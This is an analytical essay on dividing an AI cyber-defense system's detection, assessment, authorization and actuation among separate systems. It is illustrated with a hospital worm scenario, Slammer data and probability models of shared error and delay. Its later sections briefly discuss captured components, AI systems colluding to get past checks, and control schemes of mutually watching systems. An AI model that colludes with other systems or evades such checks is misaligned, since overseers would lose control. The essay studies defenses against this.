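# Dividing Detection, Assessment, Authorization and Actuation Among Separate AI Defense Systems

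## The four functions of a defense system and the case for dividing them

A defense system detects signals that may indicate a threat, assesses whether the threat is real, authorizes or refuses a response, and carries out any response it authorizes. AI systems can now perform all four functions without a person. One proposal for making such systems safer is to give each function to a separate AI system, so that none can both detect a threat and act against it. The idea borrows from older human safeguards, such as the rule that two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile. Its supporters hope to limit the damage that one mistaken or hijacked system can do, but the division also slows responses and adds points where messages can get lost.

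### A worm on a hospital network

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine on its own. The Slammer worm shows why people want automated defenses against such programs. It appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 and attacked Microsoft database servers through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, put its early doubling time at 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes it had infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines on the internet. Network operators reacted quickly by human standards, and many sites were filtering out the worm's packets within an hour. According to the same team's *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), the filters relieved clogged links but came long after the worm had reached almost every machine it could infect.

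A worm could spread even faster than Slammer did. Four members of the team that analyzed Slammer later simulated a worm that starts with a list of every vulnerable machine. Their 2004 abstract, reproduced in *The math behind Flash Worms*, reports that such a worm could saturate 95 percent of a million hosts in 510 milliseconds.

AI lets a fast-spreading worm vary its attack from one machine to the next. Slammer sent the same 404-byte packet to every target, so a single filter rule caught it. In June 2026 Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto led a team that built a prototype worm out of freely available AI models. According to the team's account on the CleverHans site, the worm finds each machine's particular weak points, including newly reported flaws and reused passwords, and then hijacks the machine's computing power. In eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026),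 Papernot told the news agency AFP that defenders could once stop a worm by fixing a known set of holes, but now have to anticipate every hole a device might present. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a small sample of surveyed experts roughly tripled their median estimate of the chance of a $10 billion worm attack in 2026 when they assumed the capability became widely available.

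Suppose a hospital group runs an AI defense on a network of several thousand machines, and a worm of the new kind gets in. One night a patient-records server starts sending thousands of packets a second to addresses it has never contacted. Machines infected by the Slammer worm averaged about 4,000 a second early on. The AI system reads the traffic logs and flags the server. This is detection, which means noticing a signal that may indicate a threat. The system then compares the traffic with other explanations, such as a backup job or a scan by the hospital's own security staff, and classifies it as a worm spreading through stolen passwords. This is assessment, which means judging whether the signal is a real threat, what kind it is and how serious it is.

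Authorization means granting or refusing permission for a particular response. Here it takes no separate step, because the hospital has configured the system to isolate machines without requesting approval. Actuation means carrying out the response. The system does this by sending a command to the network switches, which disconnect the server.

The arrangement is fast, but nothing checks the model's reading before it acts. If the traffic came from a backup, doctors lose the records server because one model made one mistake. An attacker who takes over the system controls the sensors, the judgment and the switches, and can hide a worm or shut down the hospital. The Slammer worm is a warning about the first danger. It used a port (a numbered channel for network traffic) that carried little else, so blocking the port disrupted almost nothing. Moore and colleagues note that if Slammer had spread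 through the ports that serve web pages or look up internet addresses, the filters could have done more harm than the worm. The hospital faces the same risk from a worm that logs in with real passwords, because blocking those logins could also lock out staff.

### Four systems and three hand-offs

The hospital could split its defense into a divided chain, in which a separate system performs each of the four functions. A detector can only read traffic and send alerts. An assessor receives the alerts, examines the suspect server's running programs and recent logins, and issues a finding. An authorizer weighs that finding against the disruption the response would cause. It might allow one records server to be isolated for ten minutes but refuse to cut off the intensive care ward. The authorizer could be another AI model or a policy gate, which is a program with fixed rules that approves or refuses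 a proposed action. An actuator holds the credentials for the switches and uses them only when it receives a valid permission.

Three hand-offs connect these systems. In each hand-off, one function passes information or permission to the next, using a message, a channel and rules for both. A faulty hand-off can spoil a response even when the systems on either side work perfectly. An alert that contains only "unusual traffic, server 14" gives the assessor little to check. If the assessor reports only "worm, 90 percent," the authorizer doesn't know what else the activity might be. A permission without an expiry time may still be valid when it reaches the actuator, even if staff have already cleaned the server.

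Messages also fail to arrive. A component's default on silence is what it does in that case, either holding back or acting.

| Hand-off | What passes in the hospital | Silence, and the receiver holds back | Silence, and the receiver acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection to assessment | An alert with the server's name and a traffic sample | The server goes unexamined | The assessor inspects the server whenever the detector's regular status signal stops |
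| Assessment to authorization | A finding, with the evidence behind it | No permission, and the worm goes on spreading | The authorizer permits a small standing response, such as a ten-minute isolation |
| Authorization to actuation | A permission for one action on one target | The switches stay open | The switches cut the link after a countdown, perhaps to a healthy ward |

This choice matters for a defense against worms because a worm can disrupt the network that carries the defense's messages. Slammer's traffic saturated the links of many infected sites and crashed routers and switches, so messages sent over the network under attack are likely to be lost. If the hospital's actuator holds back on silence, a worm that floods the network can also block the response to it, but if the actuator acts on silence, anyone who can jam one link can make the hospital disconnect its own wards. A separate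 control network reduces the problem at some expense. A designer can also have the actuator act on silence for brief, reversible isolations and hold back for everything else.

### Separate in which respect?

Engineers and policymakers use the word "separation" for three properties, and a hospital can buy any one of them without the other two.

Systems that do different jobs can still share permissions and weaknesses. Suppose the hospital's vendor runs four copies of one AI model under the same administrator account, with different instructions for each. Whoever hijacks the copy that reads traffic can send commands straight to the switches, because the account allows it, and all four copies have the same blind spots.

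With separate credentials, different systems hold the passwords and keys needed to act. The hospital could do this without dividing any task, by running two complete copies of its original defense, each performing all four functions, and setting the switches to carry out a command only when it arrives under both accounts. An attacker who steals one account could then no longer shut the hospital down. But the two copies would still tend to misread the same backup in the same way. This is a shared error, in which two systems make the same mistake on the same case, so neither corrects the other.

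Two systems have separate causes of failure when whatever breaks or misleads one is unlikely to do the same to the other. Sharing a developer, training data, sensors or hardware can make them fail together. To reduce this risk, the hospital might install two full defenses from rival companies, one watching network traffic and the other watching the programs on each server, and let either one cut any link. If one misses a worm, the other may well catch it. But each system still perceives and acts by itself, so an attacker who captures either one can cut any link, and a false alarm from either one can also cut links.

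Dividing the four functions so that no system can both perceive a threat and respond to it separates tasks and credentials. Whether the assessor will catch the detector's mistakes depends on what causes each system to fail, which an organization chart doesn't show.

Dividing a task also differs from duplicating a judgment. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler illustrates duplication with a bridge that needs five cables to stand. Each cable breaks about once a year and takes a day to repair. He estimates that the bridge would last roughly ten years with one spare cable and more than ten million years with five. The gain depends on the cables failing independently, and Drexler adds that a dozen redundant parts do no good if they share a fatal design error.

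In a divided defense system, the detector flags suspicious traffic, the assessor explains it, the authorizer weighs the downsides of a response, and the actuator carries the response out. A failure at any of these steps leaves the threat unanswered, so division by itself adds ways to miss a threat. It prevents a wrongful response only where a later system rechecks the evidence, for instance when the assessor can read the raw logs instead of relying on the alert. Such checks require some duplication between the systems.

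### What the human precedents guard against

Advocates of dividing AI defenses lean on three human institutions, which have rather different purposes.

The two-person rule requires two authorized people to take part in a critical act. The US Air Force uses it to keep any one person from launching a nuclear weapon, by accident or by malice. In a Minuteman missile control center, for example, two officers must turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both. Air Force policy for areas with critical weapons also requires each person to know the task well enough to notice an incorrect or unauthorized step by the other. The rule separates credentials but does not divide tasks, because both people make the same judgment about the same order. It protects the hand-off from authorization to actuation, but it does not stop a mistaken order that is authentic in form.

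Separation of duties in accounting guards against fraud and hidden error. One employee approves a payment, another issues it, and someone else records it and compares the books with the bank statement. An employee who did all of this could steal money and then erase the record of it. Accounting divides both tasks and credentials among employees, so it is a closer model for a divided chain than the missile crew is. A well-known weakness is that two employees who conspire can defeat the separation.

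*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, opens with a passage from *The Federalist* No. 51 (1788) in which James Madison says that the framers of a government must first enable it to control the governed and then "oblige it to control itself". To prevent the abuse of lawful power, Madison proposed dividing it among branches whose members have both the means and the personal motives to resist encroachment by the others. The comparison with machines is weakest on motives, because officeholders bring their own ambitions to the job, whereas the designer of an AI authorizer has to supply a substitute through training and rules.

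Drexler interpreted constitutional checks differently, as an attempt to make government more reliable through diversity and redundancy, and predicted in 1986 that people would use intelligent machines to check and balance one another. This conflates the problem of unreliable parts with that of disloyal ones, and a design that solves one may do little about the other.

### From active shields to divided roles

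The same book contains the best-known early sketch of an automated defense against runaway technology. Drexler feared replicators, microscopic machines that could copy themselves and spread, and proposed defending against them with machines that work somewhat like white blood cells. He called such a defense an active shield, to distinguish it from a fixed wall.

His worked example is a shield against nuclear missiles. Sensors in space register a thousand launches, the system classifies them as an attempted first strike, and it fires at the missiles. One system handles detection, assessment and actuation, and its builders settle authorization in advance. The shield can fire only at massive flights of missiles, it could be made unable to tell one attacking side from the other, and no general commands it from day to day. Other nations could inspect key designs, components and production steps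 to confirm what the system will not do.

Drexler left out a separate authorizer because people fear weapons that someone can fire on a whim. A shield that nobody can command threatens nobody, but adding an authorizer would make its firing depend on a whim again. This is a serious objection to the divided chain. However, Drexler's design depends entirely on the trigger. A false signal that resembles a massive launch would set off the shield, with no later step to stop it. Many threats also lack a trigger as distinctive as a thousand missiles. For example, a worm that logs in with stolen passwords produces traffic much like that of the hospital's staff.

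Some three decades later, Peterson and colleagues asked who would control the shield. They wanted "a mutually-watching system of watchers" with an open design. All parties would deploy it at the same moment, and it would take immediate physical action against any watcher that malfunctioned. This spreads power among many owners but does not divide functions, because each watcher may still both perceive and act. The protection comes from the other watchers' ability to overpower it. Peterson and colleagues admit they have no simple answer for the period before deployment, when each side has reason to strike before its rivals have a shield.

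Their paper describes one real attempt to put a barrier between detection and assessment. William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, started a surveillance system called ThinThread that filtered data and encrypted what it held on individuals. Analysts could read the data only after a judge had found probable cause to link the target with serious crime. The program ended shortly before the attacks of September 2001, and the system that eventually replaced it lacked those protections.

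Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* describes a later version of the shield. It covers monitoring, detection and defense in turn, and proposes that the components be mutually suspicious, so that if one goes rogue, the rest can gather enough force against it. It also raises a problem that dividing the later functions cannot solve, which is that automated judgments depend on sensor reports and some of the sensors may be hostile. The chapter acknowledges the largest risk, that the shield could itself turn out to be a permanent military takeover.

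In more recent writing, Drexler divides the work by role. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) describes a system in which competing AI models propose plans, humans choose among them with advice from other AI systems, specialized agents execute the chosen plan in small steps, and separate systems oversee the work and report to humans. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his summary of a series of essays, describes the same roles in terms of ordinary institutions, where planners, decision-makers, operating units and monitors do different work. This division lets people trust the structure without needing any single component to be reliable. Drexler also argues that parts with different histories, opposed roles and few channels between them would find it hard to collude to get past the checks.

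These roles only partly match the functions of a defense system. Proposing resembles the end of assessment, when a finding becomes a suggested response. Choosing is authorization, and executing is actuation. Oversight has no place in the hospital's chain as described so far, because it monitors the other systems rather than the threat. Detection has no counterpart among Drexler's roles because he had in mind large projects with budgets and milestones, where nothing has to be noticed within seconds. His scheme is therefore mainly relevant to the hand-offs from assessment to authorization and from authorization to actuation.

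It also depends on a human who chooses. At Slammer's early rate of growth, the number of infected machines multiplies more than a hundredfold in one minute, which leaves a person little time to read a summary and decide. A divided chain for fast threats therefore has to let a machine make the decision. A policy gate would work much like Drexler's 1986 trigger, in that it would be predictable but unable to account for anything its rules leave out. An AI model can weigh the particular case, but an attacker can try to mislead it.

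### Four measures

Comparing a divided chain with a single system takes four measures, and a design that does well on one may do badly on another.

A wrongful action is a response made when there is no threat or aimed at the wrong target. Examples include isolating the records server during a backup and isolating the healthy server next to the infected one.

A missed threat is a real threat that gets no response or gets one too late. Operators correctly identified the Slammer worm in January 2003, but the filters came too late for nearly every machine it infected, so it counts as a missed threat on those machines.

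Harm from one captured component means the worst outcome that can follow when a single system falls under an attacker's control or pursues aims its operators did not give it. In the hospital's chain, this harm varies widely by system. A captured detector can withhold alarms or raise false ones, but the other three systems may limit the effect. A captured actuator already holds the credentials for the switches, so it can act on them without permission unless the switches themselves check for it.

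Time to respond runs from the first detectable signal until the response takes effect, including waiting at the hand-offs. If a worm's infections double every 8.5 seconds, a chain that takes ten seconds longer than a single system lets them more than double in the extra time. Even a one-second exchange between assessor and authorizer takes too long against the simulated worm that needs only half a second, so the hospital would have to rely on protections already in place when the worm arrives.

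## Models of error and delay in a divided chain

Elementary probability and a model of exponential growth give rough estimates of how many wrongful actions a divided chain prevents and how many missed threats and how much delay it adds. These estimates depend heavily on how often two stages make the same mistake, which designers rarely know.

### Errors in a row

For the hospital's chain to isolate a healthy server, every stage has to go wrong on the same event. The detector flags harmless traffic, the assessor calls it a worm, the authorizer permits the isolation and the actuator carries it out. The probability of the whole sequence is a product:

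P(wrongful action) = P(flag) × P(confirm | flag) × P(permit | flag, confirm) × P(act | flag, confirm, permit)

The vertical bar means "given". Every factor after the first is a conditional probability, so it describes how a stage performs on the cases that earlier stages got wrong, which are not typical. The backups that reach the authorizer are the ones that look most like worms, so an authorizer that does well on a random sample of traffic may do much worse on them.

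Suppose the hospital's network produces a million harmless events a day and the detector flags 1 in 1,000 of them. The assessor then receives 1,000 false alerts a day. If it wrongly confirms 1 in 100, it passes ten mistaken findings to the authorizer. If the authorizer wrongly permits action on 1 in 100 of those, and the actuator carries out every valid permission, the hospital isolates a healthy server about once in ten days.

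Suppose the authorizer sees only the assessor's summary, "worm, 90 percent", and always agrees with it. Its factor in the product rises from 1/100 to 1, and the hospital isolates ten healthy servers a day. The hospital still runs four systems with four sets of credentials, so the hundredfold increase comes entirely from what the assessor passes to the authorizer.

Because real worms are rare, most isolations are mistaken even in the better chain. If one worm a month gets into the network, the better chain isolates about three healthy servers per worm, and the chain with the compliant authorizer isolates about 300.

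Missed threats follow a different rule, since a single failure anywhere is enough to lose one. If stage i fails to pass on a share mᵢ of the real threats that reach it, then

P(missed threat) = 1 − Π(1 − mᵢ)

where Π means that the terms for all the stages are multiplied together. Four stages that each miss 2 percent let 0.98⁴, or 92.2 percent, of threats through to a response, so together they miss 7.8 percent. To hold the whole chain to 2 percent, the hospital would need stages that each miss only about 0.5 percent. The actuator counts here as much as the models do. An expired password on the network switches loses a worm just as surely as a bad assessment.

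### When two systems make the same mistake

The once-in-ten-days figure assumes that the authorizer is no more likely than usual to err on a case that fooled the assessor. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard identity to drop that assumption. If two systems have error rates p₁ and p₂, the probability that both err on the same case is

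joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is zero when the errors are independent and rises as the two systems fail together more often. With error rates of 10 and 5 percent, the joint error is 0.5 percent at ρ = 0 and about 2.5 percent at ρ = 0.3. It cannot exceed 5 percent, because two systems cannot share more mistakes than the better one makes. It reaches that limit when ρ is about 0.69.

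With the same figures, a second opinion from the weaker system exposes 90 percent of the better system's mistakes by disagreeing with them at ρ = 0, but only about half at ρ = 0.3.

Correlation increases shared errors by a much larger factor when errors are rare. Gorbett and colleagues note that the correlation term is often small compared with the independent term, and in their tests it made up about half of the shared error. But their models were wrong on about a fifth of the false claims they judged. The hospital's assessor and authorizer each err on only 1 percent of false alerts, so the independent term is tiny. If two systems have the same error rate p and one errs, the other also errs with probability p + ρ(1 − p). The hospital's numbers therefore change as follows.

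| Error correlation ρ | Share of the assessor's mistakes that the authorizer permits | Healthy servers isolated per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 31% | 3.1 |
| 1 | 100% | 10 |

A correlation of 0.1, which would look negligible in most statistical work, multiplies wrongful actions by eleven. The last row gives the same result as the compliant authorizer, because having exactly the same blind spots as the other system has the same effect as reading only its summary. The middle rows are the realistic ones for language models, since Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of very roughly 0.25 to 0.4 between pairs of them.

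The effect on missed threats is the opposite. If all four stages miss the same 2 percent of worms, the chain misses 2 percent in total. If their misses are independent, it misses 7.8 percent, and if no two stages ever miss the same worm, it misses 8 percent. Four copies of one model would therefore miss fewer threats than four different models with the same individual miss rates, but would isolate many more healthy servers. A hospital that diversifies its systems to reduce wrongful actions should expect to miss some additional threats.

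Operators can't determine ρ from their own logs, because two systems that agree may both be right or both be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, from unlabeled verdicts alone, nobody can rule out that everything two systems jointly accept is false. Unlabeled verdicts can, however, give a minimum number of shared errors. To find it, operators put a claim and its opposite to both systems separately, for instance that a burst of traffic is a backup and that it is not. A system that accepts both claims has contradicted itself, and if both systems do so on the same pair, they share an error. In the paper's illustration, two systems judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten they also both accept the true claim, so those six shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers, while the other four look the same as correct agreement.

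Well-trained systems rarely contradict themselves, so the minimum may be close to zero whatever the true figure is. The hospital would learn more by replaying old backups and harmless test worms, for which staff already know the right answers, and counting how often the assessor and authorizer fail on the same case.

### Approval in series and in parallel

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the same trade-off in organizations that choose investment projects. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) compares two ways to arrange a pair of fallible reviewers. In a "hierarchy" they sit in series, so the upper bureau sees only projects the lower bureau has approved, and a project goes ahead only if both approve it. In a "polyarchy" they sit in parallel, and a project that one firm rejects can still go ahead at the other.

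If each reviewer approves a given project with probability p, independently of the other, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability 2p − p². The difference, 2p(1 − p), is never negative, so the polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones, however one defines good and bad. In a defense system, the reviewers approve responses instead of projects. The hospital's assessor and authorizer form a hierarchy, while two rival defenses that can each cut any link form a polyarchy.

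Which arrangement does better depends only on the cases where the reviewers disagree, since both arrangements treat unanimous verdicts alike. Let α be the share of cases that are real threats, B the harm avoided by responding to one, and C the harm of one wrongful action. If a reviewer approves a response to real threats with probability r and to harmless events with probability f, letting either reviewer act is better when

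α × B × r(1 − r) > (1 − α) × C × f(1 − f)

Suppose that two reviewers in the hospital receive 1,000 false alerts a day and one real worm a month, and that each approves a response to 98 percent of worms and 1 percent of false alerts. Letting either one act, instead of requiring both to approve, would catch an extra 0.04 worms a month, or one every two years, but would add nearly 600 wrongful isolations a month. This is worthwhile only if one missed worm does more harm than about 15,000 wrongful isolations. That might be true if each isolation disconnects an office computer for ten minutes, but it is surely false if each cuts off intensive care. The hospital could therefore sensibly let either reviewer take the mild step and require both for the drastic one.

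These results hold each reviewer's error rates fixed. When Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose their own thresholds, a hierarchy may no longer reject more bad projects than a polyarchy. Officials in the hierarchy's lower bureau can count on a second check, so their best policy is to be more lenient than the firms in a polyarchy, whose acceptances nobody reviews. A similar shift can happen unintentionally in a divided chain. Engineers who tune the assessor to improve the whole chain's results will loosen it, because the authorizer catches part of what it lets through. The added check still helps, but by less than one would calculate with fixed error rates.

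The model also assumes that each reviewer passes on only a yes or a no, without the evidence behind it. Sah and Stiglitz note that an upper bureau could judge better if it received the lower bureau's actual observation, though sending it takes resources. Sharing evidence has another drawback for AI systems, because an authorizer that relies on the assessor's evidence also inherits the faults in that evidence. The authorizer does best with the assessor's evidence and some of its own.

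### Two out of three

With three reviewers, the hospital can avoid part of the dilemma. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyzes committees in which all n members judge every case and a proposal passes if at least k approve. It shows that simple majority is the best rule when members are equally prone to both kinds of error and the good and bad cases balance in value. As the mix of cases gets worse, the best rule requires more approvals.

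Using the hospital's figures, and assuming independent errors, the arrangements compare like this.

| Who must approve a response | Healthy servers isolated per day | Worms missed by the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10 | 2% |
| Both of two | 0.1 | 4% |
| Either of two | 20 | 0.04% |
| Two of three | 0.3 | 0.12% |

Two-out-of-three voting does better than a single reviewer on both measures, which neither arrangement of two reviewers can do. It needs 50% more equipment than a pair, and its reviewers all judge the same question instead of each handling a different task. The hospital could combine voting with the divided chain by replacing the chain's single assessor with three.

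Engineers have used such votes for decades in the automatic shutdown systems of chemical plants and oil platforms, which closely resemble the divided chain. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) describes a typical system that protects a pipeline from excess pressure. Three sensors measure the pressure, a logic unit compares their readings with a limit of 48 bar, and either of two valves can shut off the flow. The sensors, logic unit and valves work in series, so the system protects the pipeline only if all three function. The sensors detect and the valves actuate. The logic unit combines assessment and authorization in one fixed rule, as a policy gate would if it read the sensors directly, so the design has only two of the divided chain's three hand-offs.

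The industry tracks the two kinds of failure separately. A failure on demand, in which the system does nothing when the pressure rises, corresponds to a missed threat. A spurious trip, in which the system closes the valves for no reason, corresponds to a wrongful action. Ye shows that a system that needs M of its N sensors to signal before it acts avoids a spurious trip as long as at least N − M + 1 of them do not signal. In two-out-of-three voting, M and N − M + 1 are both two, so one faulty sensor can neither trigger the shutdown nor prevent it. By contrast, either valve can stop the flow alone, so the second valve makes failure on demand less likely but doubles the rate of spurious closures.

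International standards require designers to specify a maximum rate of spurious trips, but according to Ye, many safety engineers overlook this limit because a needless shutdown leaves the plant in a safe state. Ye argues that spurious trips can still compromise safety, because every restart is an opportunity for human error and operators who stop trusting a system may bypass it, sometimes permanently. Operators could likewise bypass a defense system that often isolates healthy servers, and it would then miss real threats.

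Shared error limits what the vote can achieve. Safety engineers write β for the share of a component's failures that strike all the duplicates together. For three sensors with a two-out-of-three vote, Ye's general formula gives

P(failure on demand) ≈ ((1 − β)λT)² + βλT/2

where λ is the rate at which one sensor fails unnoticed and T is the time between tests. Take a sensor with a 1 percent chance of failing unnoticed between yearly tests, so that λT = 0.01. On its own it fails about 1 demand in 200. Three sensors with no common causes of failure would fail 1 in 10,000.

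In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) checked the usual values of β against some 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. For sensors of pressure, level, temperature and flow, they proposed a β of 15 percent, compared with 6 percent in the industry's handbook. For other types of equipment, they proposed 11 to 20 percent, compared with 5 to 7 percent in the handbook. In the example, the handbook's figure gives a failure on about 1 demand in 2,600, and the new one gives a failure on about 1 in 1,200. With the new figure, three sensors are six times as reliable as one, whereas they would be fifty times as reliable if their failures were independent. Some of the shared failures affected components that belonged to different safety functions, so the new values may overstate the danger to any single function.

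Hauge and colleagues trace shared failures to a root cause and a coupling factor, which exposes several components to that cause. For example, a calibration error is a root cause, and having the same technician calibrate every sensor on a tank is a coupling factor. In the reports on level sensors, a single event accounted for nine failed sensors. Designers of AI systems who cannot remove a root cause, such as misleading traffic, may still be able to remove a coupling factor, such as a common data feed. Buying different equipment is one way to do this, but Hauge and colleagues warn that technicians who look after many types of device know each of them less well.

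Shared mistakes would likewise weaken the hospital's vote. If all three reviewers made a tenth of their mistakes together, wrongful isolations would rise from 0.3 a day to about 1.2.

### What a delay costs

Moore, Shannon and colleagues' *Internet Quarantine*, a study of worm defenses that predates most AI systems, defines a defense's reaction time as the time it takes to detect an attack, notify every participating machine and activate the response. The total delay D of a divided chain has more terms. It is the sum, over all stages, of the time the case waits in line, the time the stage works on it and the time the message takes to reach the next stage.

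Suppose the hospital's detector needs 2 seconds, the assessor 10, the authorizer 6 and the actuator 1, with another second for the three hand-offs together. That makes 20 seconds if nothing waits in line. A threat that doubles every T grows during the delay by a factor of

2^(D/T)

The Slammer worm doubled about every 8.5 seconds, so it would grow about fivefold in 20 seconds, or roughly four to six times given an uncertainty of one second either way in the doubling time. If a person has to approve the response and takes five minutes, the formula gives 35 doublings and some 40 billion infected machines. Slammer infected about 75,000, and its growth slowed after about three minutes because its copies were competing for bandwidth. The formula greatly overestimates the infections at five minutes, but the delay would still use up the whole period in which a response could have limited the spread,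 because the worm had reached most of its victims by then.

| Threat | Doubling time | Growth during a 20-second chain | Growth during a five-minute approval | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer worm (2003) | 8.5 seconds | fivefold | reaches most victims | 28 seconds |
| Code Red worm (2001) | 37 minutes | 0.6% | 10% | 2 hours |
| A pathogen | 3 days | 0.005% | 0.08% | 10 days |

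For a pathogen that doubles in three days, neither delay matters. Health officials could deliberate for a week before the number of cases grew as much as Slammer did in 20 seconds. A divided chain with a human authorizer may therefore be fast enough for one threat and useless against another. The ratio D/T is a better guide to whether it is fast enough than the delay alone. Most of the argument about whether division takes too much time is about which threats a defense has to meet.

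The quarantine study uses the standard model from epidemiology, di/dt = c·i(1 − i), in which i is the infected share of the vulnerable machines and c is the rate at which an infected machine reaches others. While i is small, growth is exponential and the number of infected machines doubles every ln 2/c. Growth later slows because most of the worm's attempts hit machines it already controls. Saving an hour therefore matters much more early in the outbreak than late.

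Chance also affects how far a worm spreads. In 100 simulated outbreaks of a worm like Code Red, the worm had infected an average of 55 percent of its targets after four hours, but more than 80 percent in the worst outbreaks. Moore and colleagues advise against designing for the average case and used the 95th percentile of their simulations instead.

The most useful result for a divided chain in "Internet Quarantine" is that a defense has more time to react when each authorization covers more. The paper compares two responses to a worm like Code Red, on the generous assumption that every machine on the internet takes part in the defense. Blocking infected machines by address kept the worm below 1 percent of its targets only if the defense reacted within 20 minutes, because each newly infected machine required a new decision. Blocking every packet that carried the worm's signature, whatever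 its source, allowed up to two hours, because one decision covered all future infections.

The hospital's authorizer issues a permission for one action on one target. This limits what a captured actuator can do with it, but it slows the response because every infected machine needs its own pass through the chain. A broad permission to block a signature would allow about six times as much delay against a worm like Code Red. That advantage shrinks against a worm that changes its form and, according to the study, disappears if each copy needs its own signature. Papernot's AI worm picks a different way into each machine, so a defense against such worms may have to decide one machine at a time.

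A fast response does not make up for gaps in coverage either. In a simulation where the hundred largest internet providers filtered traffic, they blocked 99.7 percent of the paths between networks with vulnerable machines. A worm sending 100 probes a second still infected at least 18 percent of its targets, even when the defense reacted in under a second.

Queues are harder to plan for because they hardly form on a normal day. With 1,000 alerts a day and ten seconds for each, the hospital's assessor is busy about 12 percent of the time. If a worm as fast as Slammer got loose on the network and every infected machine raised one alert, there would be more than 130 alerts after a minute, and the assessor would have handled six. Clearing the rest would take over twenty minutes, while new ones kept coming. The chain, which took 20 seconds in testing, would take 20 minutes during the kind of attack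 the hospital bought it to handle. An attacker can cause the same delay without a worm by flooding the detector with suspicious but harmless traffic.

Running copies of the assessor on more computers would help, as would rules that group similar alerts into a single case. Grouping restores some of the benefit of broad permissions, but also their danger, because one wrong finding applies to many machines.

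### Buying time back

Designers have several ways to shorten the wait, and nearly all of them take something away from a check.

The authorizer can give permission before an attack. For example, it might approve ten-minute isolations of any office computer that contacts hundreds of new addresses a minute. When the assessor reports such a case, the actuator isolates the computer at once. Skipping the authorizer's six-second step cuts the delay to 14 seconds, so a Slammer-like worm grows about threefold during the delay instead of fivefold. Missile defenses such as the planned American system Golden Dome face the same pressure to settle permission early, because a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes after launch.

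Advance permission weakens the hand-off from assessment to authorization because the authorizer approves a class of cases without seeing each one. Within that class, its factor in the product returns to 1. If the standing permission covers one in twenty of the assessor's mistaken findings, wrongful isolations rise from 0.1 to about 0.6 a day. They rise further if engineers had loosened the assessor because they expected an authorizer to check its work. Anyone who removes the authorizer from the path should retune the assessor at the same time.

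A reversible first step keeps all the checks but lets the response start before they finish. The actuator could cut a machine off as soon as the detector raises an alert and reconnect it if the assessor or authorizer objects. The worm then has about three seconds to spread and grows by roughly a third. But the hospital also disconnects 1,000 healthy machines a day, most of them for ten seconds, for a total of nearly three hours of lost connection. If the actuator waits for the assessor's finding, the loss falls to one minute a day, with ten machines disconnected for six seconds each.

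This method weakens the hand-off from authorization to actuation, because permission now arrives after the act. It produces more wrongful actions but makes each one milder. The harm still depends on the machine. Ten seconds offline barely affects an office computer but could interrupt a monitor that is sending an alarm to a nurse. Someone who can trigger the detector at will could also keep a machine isolated all day by renewing a temporary isolation, so the actuator needs a limit on how often it may isolate the same machine.

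Another approach is to slow the threat without changing the chain. The quarantine study describes Matthew Williamson's proposal to limit how many new machines any computer may contact per second. Ordinary programs rarely come near such a limit, but a scanning worm hits it immediately. If every machine had the limit, a worm could spread up to ten times more slowly, though still exponentially. With a doubling time of 85 seconds, Slammer would grow by only 18 percent during a 20-second chain and to between eleven and twelve times its starting size during a five-minute approval. Throttling does not require removing any checks from the chain, because it applies to all traffic without needing a finding, but it does nothing against a worm that spreads slowly enough to stay below the limit.

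Finally, stages can run at the same time. If the assessor and authorizer both start when the alert arrives, the wait is the longer of their two times instead of the sum, and the hospital again saves six seconds. A parallel two-out-of-three vote is slightly faster still, because it can act as soon as two members agree. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) found the same ranking for organizations, with committees that judge simultaneously causing the least delay and hierarchies the most.

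Starting assessment and authorization at the same time again weakens the check between them. The authorizer can't examine the assessor's finding, because there isn't one yet. It can work out how much harm an isolation would do and grant a permission that takes effect only if the assessor confirms a worm. Or it can judge the alert itself, which avoids the assessor's mistakes, but both systems still depend on the same traffic sample from the detector.

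Parallel work also takes more computing. In series, the assessor dismisses 99 percent of false alerts before they reach the authorizer, so 1,000 alerts need about 1,010 reviews. In parallel they need 2,000, and a three-member vote needs up to 3,000. The hospital would hardly notice the difference on a quiet night, but during an outbreak the extra reviews compete for the same processors, and the resulting queue can easily add more delay than the six seconds saved.

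## Arguments about captured and colluding components

An authorizer that catches 99 percent of an assessor's accidental errors may catch none of the false assessments an attacker sends through it, because the attacker chooses which cases to send. Error rates from ordinary backups are therefore a poor guide to how the hospital's chain behaves when one component is captured. Computer security engineers have worked since the 1970s on limiting what a captured program can do. AI safety researchers have argued, mostly without experiments, about whether several such programs would collude.

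### Keeping power away from the exposed part

Two of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) apply directly to the divided chain. Under least privilege, every program and user has only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit after someone misuses a privilege. Separation of privilege requires two keys to open a lock. Different programs, organizations or people can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The paper's examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the two-person rule for nuclear weapons.

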